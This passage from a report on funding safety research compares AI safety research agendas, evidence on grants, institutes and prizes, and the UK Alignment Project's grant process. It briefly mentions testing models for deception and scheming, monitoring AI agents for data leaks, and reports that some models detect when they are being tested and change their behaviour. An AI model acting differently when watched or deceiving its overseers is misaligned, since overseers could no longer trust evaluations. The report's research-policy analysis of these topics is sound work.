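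enough for third place. If one expert changes a 5 to a 4, the score drops to 37 and the project falls to seventh, although its ordinary average has moved only from 4.4 to 4.3. With an effort score of 5 and three existing efforts, the project's cost-effectiveness is 46 ÷ (5 × 4) = 2.3. If nobody else were working on it, the figure would be 9.2.

Dividing by the number of efforts counts each one as an equal contribution. This seems to undervalue a second team with a different idea and overvalue a fifth team repeating the first one's work. The method also depends on finding the existing efforts, and companies often keep theirs private.

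| Rank | Survey, by promise | Security agenda, by importance | Security agenda, by cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow (21.25) | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI (46.89) | Public hub of security guidance (2.29) |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (20.22) | Sharing intelligence on threats with AI companies (46.75) | Protocols for auditing AI companies (1.74) |
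| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion (20.19) | Rules for what AI agents may access (46.00) | Specifications for expert mock attacks (1.27) |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents (19.70) | Hardware that protects models while they run (42.73) | Advice on responding to incidents (1.00) |
| 5 | Testing for hacking ability (19.13) | AI that writes more secure code (41.00) | Risk management for AI agents (0.84) |

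The two agenda columns have no items in common because the formula's denominator varies far more than its numerator. The published scores imply that effort × (existing efforts + 1) is about 4 for the hub of guidance and roughly 2,000 for the protective hardware. The hardware scored about five times as high for importance, but this hardly affected the ranking. The formula therefore favours documents that take little effort and that few people are writing. These may well be worth having, but most of them aren't research.

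Three researchers from Irregular, a company that sells audits and mock attacks, helped write the agenda, which ranks those two services second and third for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses this. Workshop participants supplied the importance scores and RAND had the paper independently reviewed, but Irregular's researchers helped design the method. A funder would be wise to get new scores for those two items.

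The Singapore Consensus lists 13 research headings under four themes: assessing risk, building safer systems, controlling them after release, and preparing society for failures. Its organisers drafted it from the *International AI Safety Report* and other research agendas, and revised it over several rounds of comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, many of them at a meeting in May 2026. The document names some urgent topics, including tests that a model can't recognise as tests and the misuse of AI for hacking. But it doesn't score topics, and contributors from rival companies and governments would have struggled to agree on what to leave out. A funder who can afford only three topics gets little help in choosing them.

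AISI's research agenda is mainly a plan for the institute's own staff. It groups work by danger, such as cyber attacks or the misuse of biology and chemistry, and by remedy, and it gives no scores. Of the four lists, only AISI's comes from a body that can fund research. AISI's international fund has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 alignment projects, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

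All these lists prominently feature keeping AI agents under control. The survey and the security agenda also both describe protective hardware as important and hard to deliver. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be, because the authors read much of the same literature and move in the same circles.

The main disagreements come from differences in scope. O'Brien and colleagues left out policy and social measures, while the Singapore group made preparing society a separate theme in 2026. The survey's threshold of 100 deaths or $10 billion tends to lower the ranking of sexual deepfakes and harm to vulnerable users, both of which the Singapore group treats as urgent. A funder therefore has to decide which harms count before comparing scores.

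### How lists fail

Averages from small panels are too uncertain to support an exact ranking. In the security agenda, the experts' 1–5 ratings for a project had a typical spread, or standard deviation, of 0.89. If four people in the survey disagreed that much, their average would have a standard error of 0.89 ÷ √4, or about 0.45. For an area with scores like those in the top 15, that makes promise uncertain by roughly 2.7 points in either direction, while first and fifteenth place are only 4.25 points apart. Raters probably agreed more closely on the top areas, where scores were near the maximum, but the order within the top 15 still means little. Funders would do better to sort problems into a few broad groups and pay for more opinions on the borderline cases.

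Vague items make it hard for reviewers to compare proposals. The tenth item in the survey, for example, is managing conflicts between different values. One team might propose to study what a chatbot should say when honesty would hurt someone, and another how to combine the preferences of millions of users. Reviewers would have no common test for judging them. A better item would be to find out whether a monitoring tool can catch 95 per cent of an agent's attempts to leak data without raising more than one false alarm a day. Researchers would know what to build, and the companies that run agents could use the result.

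Some problems don't need more research. The Singapore group thinks that the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images is fairly mature and that the main challenge is getting companies to adopt common safeguards. Grants would do little there, so a funder should pass the item to a regulator.

A list of research problems also needs an owner who can fund the work. The NNI's strategy had no such owner, and neither do three of the four AI lists. Gekker and colleagues call their list a first draft and invite companies, governments and researchers to take up whichever items suit them. If the work is left to volunteers, the hub of guidance will probably be finished long before the protective hardware.

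Old lists can also mislead. The survey closed in March 2025, when specialists thought that $10 million would achieve a lot in testing models for deception. By May 2026 the Singapore group had reported that some models could detect when they were being tested and change their behaviour, which makes such tests harder to trust. The Singapore organisers have updated their list once, after a year. An AI list seems to need revising at least once a year, and sooner if a new model overturns an assumption behind the scores.

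### What to record about each problem

An importance score doesn't show how to fund a problem. The Council's 2012 committee borrowed its criteria for judging nanotechnology research from earlier reviews of air-pollution studies. Two of the criteria are whether a finding would help someone make a decision and whether it would arrive in time. Neither AI formula covers these points, so the funder should note them beside each score, along with two other facts.

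One consideration is whether several teams can work on the problem separately. Ten groups can each try a different way of catching a deceptive model, and if one fails, the others can carry on. A tamper-resistant module for storing a model, by contrast, needs chip designers, security engineers and data-centre operators to work on the same device. O'Brien and colleagues similarly recommend independent tests for funders with less than $10 million and two years, and coordinated programmes for larger security projects.

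The record for each problem should also list the equipment or access the work requires. A theorist may need only a salary, but someone testing the newest AI models needs permission from the companies that own them, and a toxicologist needs pure samples whose properties another laboratory has checked. If one problem depends on the solution to another, as studies of silver in rivers depend on a way to detect it, the record should say so.

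| Problem | Can teams work separately? | What they need | When someone needs the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard nanomaterial samples | Partly; each laboratory can make one material to a common specification | Purification and measuring equipment | Before toxicity studies begin |
| Tests for deceptive AI models | Yes | Access to the newest models | Before each major release |
| Tamper-resistant storage for AI models | Hardly | Hardware engineers and a data centre for trials | Before a capable thief makes the attempt |
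| Safeguards that survive retraining | Yes | Downloadable models and computing power | Before downloadable models gain the dangerous ability |

The deadlines in the last column can be short. According to estimates in the Singapore Consensus, AI models that anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, researchers may have less than a year to find a safeguard that users of a downloadable model can't remove. A three-year grant awarded at that point would finish too late for the first downloadable model with that ability, so the funder would have to support the work before the ability appears.

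## Choosing between grants and an institute

Once a funder has recorded what each problem needs, it can start to choose who should work on it. There is almost no evidence on whether grants or institutes work better, although governments have used both for decades. According to Nintil, a science-policy blog, Pierre Azoulay and Danielle Li, economists who study science funding, wrote in 2020 that they knew of no empirical comparison between grants to outside researchers and research in a funder's own laboratories.

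The closest evidence compares one kind of grant with another, mostly in medicine. It is still relevant because an institute's staff can spend years on a problem without reapplying for money, unlike most grant holders, and economists have measured the effect of a similar difference between types of grant.

### Long support and short projects

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) is an American charity that pays biomedical scientists to follow their own judgment. In the 1990s, universities nominated candidates, and HHMI supported those it chose for five years. The first review was lenient, and HHMI renewed its support more than 80 per cent of the time. Scientists who weren't renewed got two more years of funding to wind down. The R01, NIH's standard project grant, paid for specific aims over three to five years, and the funding stopped at once if NIH didn't renew it.

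In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes and 92 who held MERIT awards, which NIH gives to highly promising projects. According to an MIT News report on an early version, they tracked all the scientists' papers through 2006.

Before any adjustment, the Hughes scientists had written three times as many papers in the most-cited 1 per cent of their field as the prize winners had. But HHMI picks people who are already doing very well, so Azoulay and colleagues looked at how output changed after the appointment, and reweighted the prize winners to resemble likely Hughes appointees. By their preferred estimate, an appointment raised a scientist's total output by 39 per cent and the number of papers in the top 1 per cent by 96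 per cent.

The Hughes scientists also moved into new topics more often, judging by the keywords on their papers, and a wider range of journals cited them. They published 35 per cent more papers that did worse, by citations, than anything they had written before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues put a lot of weight on these failures. Picking talented people would explain more hits, but it wouldn't obviously explain more failures, whereas people who take bigger risks should produce more of both.

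José Luis Ricón, who writes Nintil, doubts that the reweighting fully corrected for differences between the two groups. Before their appointments, the Hughes scientists already had, on average, 2.28 times as many top-1-per-cent papers as the prize winners, and by the end of their careers the ratio had grown only to 2.65. Azoulay and colleagues' statistical model of whom HHMI would choose explained just 16 per cent of the variation. The comparison left out most of what the panel saw in a candidate, for example at interview.

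Ricón compares the problem to picking fund managers. Among the hundred funds with the best results over five years, some have good managers and others have been lucky, and their records look the same until the lucky ones' results drop. If HHMI's panel can tell good scientists from lucky ones and an economist with a table of citations can't, the Hughes group will pull ahead even if the money has no effect. The prize winners' output of top papers did decline, and the paper doesn't explain why.

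Azoulay and colleagues also report a more cautious estimate of 43 per cent. They acknowledge that their preferred method, which gives the 96 per cent figure, is more exposed to trends that began before the appointment. The result for new topics is weaker still. One measure, the age of the keywords, differs by about 0.027 years, or ten days.

Azoulay and colleagues had anticipated some of this. The two groups had worked on similarly novel topics beforehand, so HHMI doesn't seem to have chosen people who were already branching out. Scientists also couldn't apply to HHMI, which makes it less likely that adventurous people sorted themselves into the programme, though Ricón replies that universities know what HHMI likes and nominate accordingly. Azoulay and colleagues concede that a very shrewd panel could still explain the results.

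The study makes it likely that long, forgiving support helps very able scientists take risks. How much it helps is unclear, and 43 per cent is a safer figure to plan with than 96. The Hughes scientists had a smaller lead over the MERIT holders, with about as many papers in the top 5 per cent and 50 per cent more in the top 1 per cent. The lead may be smaller because NIH's longer awards have some of the same effect, or because the MERIT holders were stronger scientists to begin with.

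No one knows whether the HHMI model scales, either. Azoulay told MIT News that the conclusion was not that NIH should become HHMI. HHMI's panel looked for scientists who already had a high-impact paper without their mentor's name on it. Few people in a young field like AI safety have such a record, so a government copying HHMI there would have much less information for choosing whom to fund.

NIH has its own smaller scheme, the Director's Pioneer Award, which pays a scientist about $700,000 a year for five years based on a short research plan. Evaluators compared 35 early winners with Hughes investigators, unsuccessful finalists and matched R01 holders, and asked 94 experts to rate 1,923 of the groups' most prominent papers. The experts rated the winners' work well above that of the R01 holders and slightly below that of the Hughes investigators.

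The same money spent on randomly chosen R01s would have produced about twice as many papers as the Pioneers did, and usually more citations in total. The Pioneers' advantage was in their very best papers. A funder who needs one exceptional idea, such as a new way to detect deception in an AI model, therefore has some reason to back a few people generously, while one who needs toxicity measurements for 200 nanomaterials should probably fund many ordinary grants.

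An earlier evaluation of the award also followed unsuccessful applicants. About 80 per cent of them pursued at least part of the proposed research anyway, and 24 per cent pursued all of it. A safety funder should expect something similar, and so should not credit a programme with everything its grantees produce.

All of these studies measure papers, and none measures whether the research reduced any harm. In safety research, the two can be very different. A careful study that finds a suspected hazard to be harmless may save a regulator years of work but get few citations, so it could count as a failure by the Hughes study's measure. A clever new way to break an AI model's safeguards may get hundreds of citations without making any model safer.

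### Block funding and programme managers

Block funding is a lump sum that an institution divides among its own researchers, without making them compete with outsiders for each project. It is the closest thing universities have to an institute's budget.

In *Funding Model and Creativity in Science*, Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018) found that Japanese research projects on competitive grants were, on average, more novel than those on block funds. But this held only for high-status researchers, such as senior and male ones. For junior and female researchers, competitive grants were associated with less novelty. One plausible reason is that reviewers will back an unusual idea from someone they already trust, while newcomers learn to propose something safe. If so, a grant competition in a field with many young researchers may produce fewer new ideas than the average suggests.

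Sandström and Van den Besselaar (2018), in *Funding, Evaluation, and the Performance of National Research Systems*, compared countries by how much their output of highly cited papers grew for each extra per cent of funding. The efficient systems tended to combine a good deal of institutional funding with serious evaluation afterwards. The less efficient ones tended to control research in advance, through competitive project grants or powerful university managers. This evidence is only suggestive because countries differ in many other ways, but it fits the Hughes results reasonably well.

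Two better tests were available, and nobody seems to have run them. Canada's health research agency used to put about $100 million of its $600 million a year into seven-year Foundation Grants, which supported a scientist's whole programme. The agency decided to end them because of inequities between genders, fields and institutions. Ricón looked for an analysis of whether they had led to better science and found none. The second test would compare R01 holders with the roughly 1,200 lead scientists on NIH's own staff, who take up about a tenth of its budget and don't have to apply for grants.

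Ricón offers a crude comparison of Nobel Prizes instead. NIH's own scientists have won six, or five for every 1,000 lead scientists now on staff. The rate is 128 per 1,000 at HHMI and about 0.5 per 1,000 among everyone NIH funds. These rates are weak evidence of the funding's effect, because they divide historical prizes by today's headcount and HHMI recruits people who are already near the top. Critics of NIH's in-house programme say rigid federal pay made it extremely hard to hire or keep the best people. That would be a worse problem in AI, where companies pay far more.

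The evidence on programme-manager agencies is no better. Accounts of DARPA usually start with its successes, such as the network that grew into the internet, and trace them back to the managers. They therefore can't show how often strong managers backed the wrong projects, or whether ordinary grants would have done as well with the same money.

ARPA-E, a US Energy Department agency modelled on DARPA, allows a slightly fairer test. *Patenting and Business Outcomes for Cleantech Startups* (Goldstein, Doblinger, Baker and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with applicants it had rejected and with other clean-technology firms. The funded firms patented more than every comparison group. They did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than other clean-technology firms.

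The study is small, covering 25 firms and one year of awards. It also can't isolate the effect of the managers, since ARPA-E chose and funded the firms as well as supervising them. DARPA has a military that wants to buy what it makes, an advantage that a safety programme may lack. If a manager steers a project to a working safety tool, a regulator or a company still has to adopt it.

### A mission run from the centre

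The US Special Virus Cancer Program was a large attempt to direct basic research centrally. In 1964 the National Cancer Institute (NCI) began looking for viruses that cause human leukaemia, and it later widened the search to other cancers. Biologists already knew that viruses cause cancer in chickens and mice. If some also caused cancer in people, doctors might be able to vaccinate against them.

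Under a grant, a scientist proposes the work, but the virus programme relied mostly on contracts, in which NCI staff decided what work they wanted and paid a laboratory to do it. Nicholas Wade's *Special Virus Cancer Program* (1971), a news article in *Science*, called the effort a "biological moonshot" and noted its heavy use of formal planning techniques. In the 1973 fiscal year, NCI spent $42 million on 131 contracts, or about $320,000 each, according to the Cancer History Project (1974).

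Outside scientists complained so much that NCI's advisory board set up a nine-member committee under the geneticist Norton Zinder. According to The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* (1974), the committee recommended keeping the programme but moving most of its research from contracts to grants, spreading the research among more scientists and changing its review groups. The Cancer Letter also reported that the board agreed and appointed three of its members to see that NCI followed through.

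The hunt largely failed. A New York laboratory reported signs of retroviruses, the type behind many animal leukaemias, in a range of human cancers, but the claims didn't hold up. Robert Gallo's group at NCI found the first real human retrovirus, HTLV-1, and published it in 1980, after the programme had ended. Gallo recalls in *Reflections on Some of the Exceptional Features of HTLV-1 and HTLV-1 Research* that the *Journal of Virology* rejected the first major manuscript, with its editor more or less insisting that everyone knew there were no human retroviruses. He thinks the earlier false claims had helped create that prejudice, so overconfident research may also have made a correct result harder to publish.

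Still, the programme paid for standard stocks of viruses and reagents that many laboratories used, and these helped to build modern molecular biology. *Steve Oroszlan*, a memoir by a scientist on one of the supported teams, also credits the virologist Robert Huebner, one of the programme's leaders, with backing work outside his own interests. That team surveyed cancer patients for signs of adenoviruses, a common family of viruses that cause tumours in newborn hamsters. The results were negative, and the team dropped the research.

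Contracts seem to have worked when NCI knew what it wanted, such as a purified virus, which it could specify, order and check on delivery. Nobody could specify how to find a human cancer virus, or even be sure that one existed, yet central planning committed much of the money to guesses about one family of viruses. Papillomaviruses, which cause nearly all cervical cancer, belong to a different family, and a German group discovered their link to the disease.

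One case can't settle whether grants or an institute is the better choice in general. The programme's academic critics had an interest in the outcome too, since most of them depended on grants and stood to gain if NCI moved the money into grants.

### Laboratories between a grant and an institute

Since 2025 the US government has been trying something between grants and an institute. In August 2025 Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed that federal agencies fund independent laboratories outside the universities. IFP's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* calls for 25 "X-Labs", each with $10–50 million a year for seven years.

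The plan has three main types of laboratory. One would do open-ended basic science with the best team it could assemble, one would build a specific missing tool or dataset, and one would give out small grants. Planning grants of $1–3 million would help new teams prepare. No more than 70 per cent of the laboratories could win a second term, so there would always be room for new ones.

Part of the argument for an institute is that grants are too small. An R01 pays for about $600,000 of work a year, which is too little for a project that needs engineers, biologists and a lot of computing in one place. On this view, DARPA doesn't fill the gap because it pays for projects rather than supporting organisations for the long term. There are some precedents in philanthropy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* reports that the non-profit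 Convergent Research has launched ten "focused research organisations", temporary teams that work on problems such as brain mapping or software for mathematics.

NSF took up the idea quickly. In December 2025 it announced Tech Labs, a programme with awards of $10–50 million a year for at least four years, according to AIP's *NSF to Issue Large, ‘Flexible’ Grants to Nontraditional Teams*. In May 2026 NSF renamed the programme X-Labs and promised $1.5 billion over ten years.

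The awards come in stages (NSF, 2026). A team first gets up to $1.5 million for nine months of planning. If NSF approves, the team then gets $10–50 million a year for two to three years, and after another review it can get the same funding for a further two to three years. So the four years in the original announcement now depend on passing a review halfway. NSF pays when a team meets agreed milestones, which the two sides can renegotiate as the work changes. The laboratory must control its own money, hiring, research direction and patents, and its senior people must work there full time once the planning stage ends.

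NSF controls its laboratories more closely than Watney's plan would. His basic-science laboratories would have seven years to pursue open questions, while NSF's must keep meeting targets. NSF's programme is also much smaller. Funding 25 laboratories for seven years would cost $1.75 billion even at the minimum of $10 million a year each, which is more than the programme's whole ten-year budget. If each laboratory received $50 million a year for six years, the budget would cover only five.

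NSF hadn't listed any awards by early December 2026. The first teams were due to begin planning that month and full-scale work in September 2027, while NSF was still taking proposals on other topics. The five topics chosen so far include scientific instruments, components for quantum computers and AI for physical systems, but none is about safety. Safety teams would also be an awkward fit, because NSF wants technologies that private investors will eventually take over and excludes proposals that mainly build a test facility.

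So the programme offers no evidence on results yet. R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* reported in the summer of 2026 that NSF hadn't written the criteria for the big awards, though proposals were coming due. Vague criteria make it harder to judge later whether a team failed. Watney himself told AIP that it isn't a true experiment unless it can fail. He added that choosing the right team matters more when an award is this large.

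### Combining grants and prizes

A grant lowers the cost of doing research, and a prize rewards the result. Carnehl and Schneider (2022) use a mathematical model in *A Quest for Knowledge* to work out when a funder should use grants, prizes or both.

In the model, questions lie along a line, and neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. Think of the toxicity of silver particles of different sizes. Suppose that researchers have tested particles 20 and 60 nanometres wide, and nothing else. Between two tested sizes a distance *X* apart, the uncertainty about a size at distance *d* from one of them is proportional to

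*d*(*X* − *d*) ÷ *X*.

At 40 nanometres this gives 20 × 20 ÷ 40 = 10. Beyond the largest tested size, the uncertainty grows with distance, reaching 20 at 80 nanometres, twice as much as at 40. A regulator who has to rule on a 40-nanometre particle can make a decent guess, but a guess about an 80-nanometre particle would be less reliable.

Someone who tests 61 nanometres learns almost nothing new, while someone who tests 500 learns about that size but too little about the sizes in between for the result to be of much use yet. The immediate value of a discovery is therefore highest at a moderate distance from what people already know. Carnehl and Schneider assume that researchers gain in proportion to this value, so researchers have no reason to go much further.

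A grant makes every question cheaper to study, but even a grant that covered the whole cost wouldn't get someone to test 500 nanometres. If the funder wants that test done, it has to reward the discovery itself. This can be worthwhile in the long run, because the distant result gives later researchers a second known point to work from, which makes the gap easier to fill. Carnehl and Schneider find that encouraging such distant discoveries is worthwhile if the funder is patient and research is neither very cheap nor very expensive. A funder who cares only about immediate benefits may still do best with a mixture of grants and rewards, because the mixture leads researchers to work harder.

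This model is too abstract to set a budget by, but it gives a reason to doubt that grants alone will get people to work on distant questions. However, an AI safety funder who expects dangerous AI models within two years can't wait for others to fill the gap between a distant question and current knowledge. That funder should mostly fund research on questions close to what is already known.

Another drawback of prizes is that entrants cover their own costs. A staged competition avoids this. In March 2026 NSF announced eight winners, out of 130 applicants, in a challenge to recover useful metals from waste. Each gets up to $2 million for ten months' work. Up to six of them can then get $2.5 million each, and up to four of those another $3 million each, so the whole competition could cost $43 million. The organisers also moved quickly. They chose the winners seven weeks after the deadline, and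 the teams had access to their first $1 million a week later.

### Matching the form to the problem

This evidence gives a funder reasons to prefer grants or an institute for a given kind of problem, though it does not show that either is better overall. Most of those reasons fall under four questions.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work need secret access, for example to unreleased AI models? | A dedicated institute, or outsiders whom it vets | Any form |
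| Must one team do the whole job? | An independent laboratory or programme-manager agency if the job has an end; an institute if it doesn't | Project grants or a targeted call |
| Are there several plausible methods? | Many grants, plus a prize if it is easy to check who has succeeded | A contract for the known method |
| Does someone need the answer within about a year? | A body that already exists, or a fast competition | Time to set up a new laboratory |

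The first consideration is whether the research needs confidential access, because that need rules out some forms of funding. An AI company may let a few vetted government staff test a model before release, but it is unlikely to do the same for the holders of 60 university grants.

The second question is mostly about scale. A budget of $30 million a year would pay for 50 grants the size of an R01, but none of those groups could build a complicated device alone. The virus programme went wrong on the third question, because NCI planned as though it knew the method. To judge urgency, a funder can compare the deadline with the time each form of funding takes to start. Proposals for NSF's first X-Labs were due in July 2026, and full-time work begins 14 months later. In the metals challenge, money arrived eight weeks after the application deadline. An existing institute can move its staff onto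 a problem within days.

Sometimes the answers conflict, which often suggests that the problem should be split. For example, an institute such as AISI is suited to testing the newest AI models for deception because it has standing access to them and may have only weeks before release. Ten university groups can develop the tests by each trying a different method on models that anyone can download, and the institute can then run the best ones on the closed models. Most new methods will probably fail, so long grants that tolerate failure are a reasonable way to fund their development.

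Tamper-resistant storage for AI models is a job for a single team, so the X-Labs structure suits it better than grants do. A government could pay three teams $1.5 million each to plan, then give the best one $30 million a year for three years. The planning stage would cost $4.5 million out of $94.5 million, or about 5 per cent, which is a small price for reducing the risk of committing to the wrong design. One milestone might be that professional attackers can't extract the model after a week alone with the device. Some of the staff would need security clearance to learn how real thieves work. Because starting up would take a year or more, the government would have to begin well before it expected a serious attempt at theft.

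Teams developing safeguards that survive retraining can work separately, have several methods to try, and need only downloadable models. That points to a targeted call for proposals with quick decisions. A prize would also fit because success is fairly easy to check. An independent group of attackers could get a month and a fixed amount of computing power to try to remove each safeguard, and the funder would pay for those that held. Grants would cover the teams' costs so that university groups could afford to enter. Because attackers will keep improving, the funder might pay half the prize at once and the other half only if the safeguard still holds a year later.

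## Running a grant programme

Even when grants suit a problem, the funder has to run the programme well, which means writing a call, attracting applicants, choosing among their proposals, agreeing contracts, supporting the researchers and publishing what they find. The Alignment Project is a good example because AISI, which leads it, has put most of the project's rules online.

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101, and 60 won funding, a success rate of at most 7.5 per cent. If the whole £27 million went to those 60 projects, the average award was £450,000, but awards varied a lot. Four Canadian projects each get 165,000 Canadian dollars (about £90,000) for one year, with a possible second year, as Brooks reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global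 AI safety initiative* (2026).

### Writing the call

AISI built the call around two questions: how people can stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how developers can design systems that don't attempt them. AISI listed priority areas but was willing to consider good ideas outside them. A call this broad suits a field where nobody knows which approach will work, but it also means reviewers must compare proposals with almost nothing in common.

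According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), applicants could ask for between £50,000 and £1 million, and the funders were prepared to consider more. The grants were short. Most projects could run for 6 to 24 months, but AISI recommended only four to six months for those it paid for directly. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham asked a national sample of American academics how hypothetical grants of varying size and length would change their research. Longer grants made people more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Longer grants alone therefore probably won't get bold ideas from young researchers, who also need a job to go back to.

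AISI's *How to apply* set a fast timetable. The call opened on 30 July 2025 and closed six weeks later. AISI allowed one week for shortlisting and four weeks for shortlisted teams to write full applications, and aimed to announce decisions between 5 and 19 November. The government announced the awards in February 2026, about 29 weeks after the launch instead of the planned 14 to 16. Some winners may have heard earlier, but five months from deadline to announcement is a long time in a field where downloadable models can catch up with closed ones in three to twelve months.

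### Moving researchers onto a new problem

In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI explicitly invited applications from people who had never worked on alignment, and the winners come from a wide range of fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for example, are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

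The best evidence on how hard it is to get researchers to change topics comes from medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied targeted calls at NIH, which typically set aside $2–3 million each for a narrow topic such as treatments for opioid abuse. Myers first measured how close each scientist's past papers were to the aims of each call, using a US National Library of Medicine algorithm that gives two documents a high score when both make heavy use of the same rare terms. Two papers on Zika vaccines would score far higher than two that only mention DNA.

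Myers then looked at who applied. In his model, a scientist enters a competition when

value of the money on offer − cost of entering > 0.

The value of applying for a grant depends on how much funding is available, how many competitors the scientist expects and how well the topic fits their past work. If scientists whose work is further from the topic apply only when more funding is available, application patterns show how much extra money it takes to attract scientists from a given distance.

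Getting scientists to change direction takes a lot of money. Shifting a scientist's direction by one standard deviation required a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the 2018 abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). That is a small shift. Going by Myers's examples, for someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing one against a relative of HIV. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) puts the cost of a 30 per cent change of topic, which is common in Myers's data, at roughly $4 million, more than any of NIH's usual grants pays.

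Myers also tested whether winning a grant changed scientists' work. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. Even so, targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, and Myers estimates that the extra output may more than offset the extra cost.

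Four million dollars is about £3 million, three times the Alignment Project's usual ceiling. The project may still get some researchers to change topic, because switching should cost an economist much less than a biologist with a laboratory full of equipment. Winners can also get cloud computing and regular help from an AISI researcher, which make switching easier. This support may well do more for newcomers than a larger grant, though nobody seems to have measured it.

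Some of AISI's rules conflict with its invitation to newcomers. Teams can't spend the money on training, because AISI expects them to have the necessary skills already, and career changers with no record of successful work in the field are less likely to win funding. Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. A safety funder could try such grants cheaply, since nine £50,000 grants for learning the field would cost as much as one average Alignment Project award.

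When changing topics is difficult, applicants are tempted to describe their old work in the words of the call. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) tested for something like this in 21 targeted calls that a Swedish foundation ran between 2011 and 2018. It used software to compare the text of each call with the papers of winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who hadn't applied. Applicants shifted towards a call's topic more than non-applicants did, but winners shifted no more than rejected applicants.

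Relabelling could produce that result. A more innocent explanation is that writing the proposal gave all applicants new ideas and contacts, and the losers found other money to pursue them. Either way, the grant itself did not steer the research. Myers's finding that winners did move, at least for a few years, deserves more weight on this point because his comparison better rules out other differences between winners and losers. But a funder can run the Swedish check on its own programme for very little money, by comparing each winner's papers from before and after the award with the call for proposals. It could also ask applicants what they would do without the grant. For its smaller Challenge Fund, AISI asked for research that would not otherwise happen.

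### Reviewing the proposals

AISI kept its initial application form short, with 500 words for the problem, 500 for deliverables and 200 for the budget. Only shortlisted teams wrote a full proposal. If the form took three days and a full proposal another 15, the 800 applicants would have spent about 3,900 working days in total, compared with at least 12,000 if everyone had written a full proposal at the start.

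The first stage of review was probably the weakest. AISI received more than 800 forms of up to 1,200 words each, which could total nearly a million words, and planned to finish reviewing them within a week of the deadline. The reviewers were its own research sponsors, the staff who later help shortlisted teams improve their proposals. Rejected applicants got no individual feedback. AISI kept the sponsors off the second-stage panel so that nobody judged a proposal they had helped to write.

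AISI ran its earlier competition for systemic safety grants differently. The grants paid for research on protecting services and infrastructure that use AI, such as hospitals and telecoms networks. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, managed the review.

| | Alignment Project, first round | Systemic safety grants |
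|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 800 | More than 300 |
| Shortlisted | 101 | 82 |
| Awards | 60 | 20 |
| Share of applicants who won | At most 7.5% | At most 6.7% |
| Share of shortlist that won | 59% | 24% |
| Size of award | £50,000 to £1 million | Up to £200,000 |
| Who made the first cut | AISI's research sponsors | More than 150 outside reviewers |
| Who made the final choice | A selection board, after an independent panel | AISI, after an expert panel |

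Applications for the systemic grants probably got a more careful first reading, but 62 teams reached the last stage and were not funded. A shorter shortlist is kinder to applicants and makes it worthwhile to mentor each finalist. The Alignment Project was also lucky that new partners, including OpenAI, nearly doubled its initial £15 million. At the same average award, the initial fund would have paid for only 33 projects, about a third of the shortlist.

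### Noisy scores and cautious choices

Expert reviewers often disagree about the same proposal. In a 2018 experiment by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, 43 reviewers scored 25 NIH grant applications, and two reviewers' scores were hardly more alike when they scored the same application than when they scored different ones.

A small panel can easily rank similar proposals in the wrong order. Suppose reviewers mark from 1 to 5, and the marks for each proposal have a standard deviation of 0.9. If one proposal is truly 0.3 points better than another and each has three reviewers, the weaker one will come out ahead about a third of the time. With 12 reviewers each, this falls to about a fifth of the time, but it takes four times as much reviewing. A funder can check for this problem by sending some proposals to two separate panels and counting how often their decisions differ.

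Some funders use a partial lottery, in which reviewers accept the best proposals, reject the weak ones and draw lots among those they can't rank. For the Alignment Project's 101 finalists, that might mean funding the best 45, rejecting the weakest 25 and drawing 15 winners from the other 31.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots among eligible proposals for its Explorer Grants since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots to break ties. The British Academy began a partial lottery for small grants in 2022 and reported more applications from a wider range of people. These schemes show that lotteries are workable, but it is still unclear whether they lead to better research. If reviewers' scores carry information, drawing from too wide a pool will discard some of it. One big advantage of a lottery is that winners and losers differ only by chance, so a funder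 can compare them later to learn what the grant achieved. With 15 winners and 16 losers, the comparison could detect only a large effect, but combining several rounds could reveal a smaller one.

Navarra (2015), in *The choice*, argues that very low success rates already make a competition resemble a lottery. His model assumes that a proposal's value rises steeply with its score, and calculates the cut-off that captures the most value with the fewest awards. The result is to fund between 17 and 49 per cent of proposals, depending on how steep the rise is. The Alignment Project's success rate is well below that range. But the range isn't a target, because the model weighs a unit of value against a rejected proposal in a fairly arbitrary way. The model also assumes that the scores are accurate.

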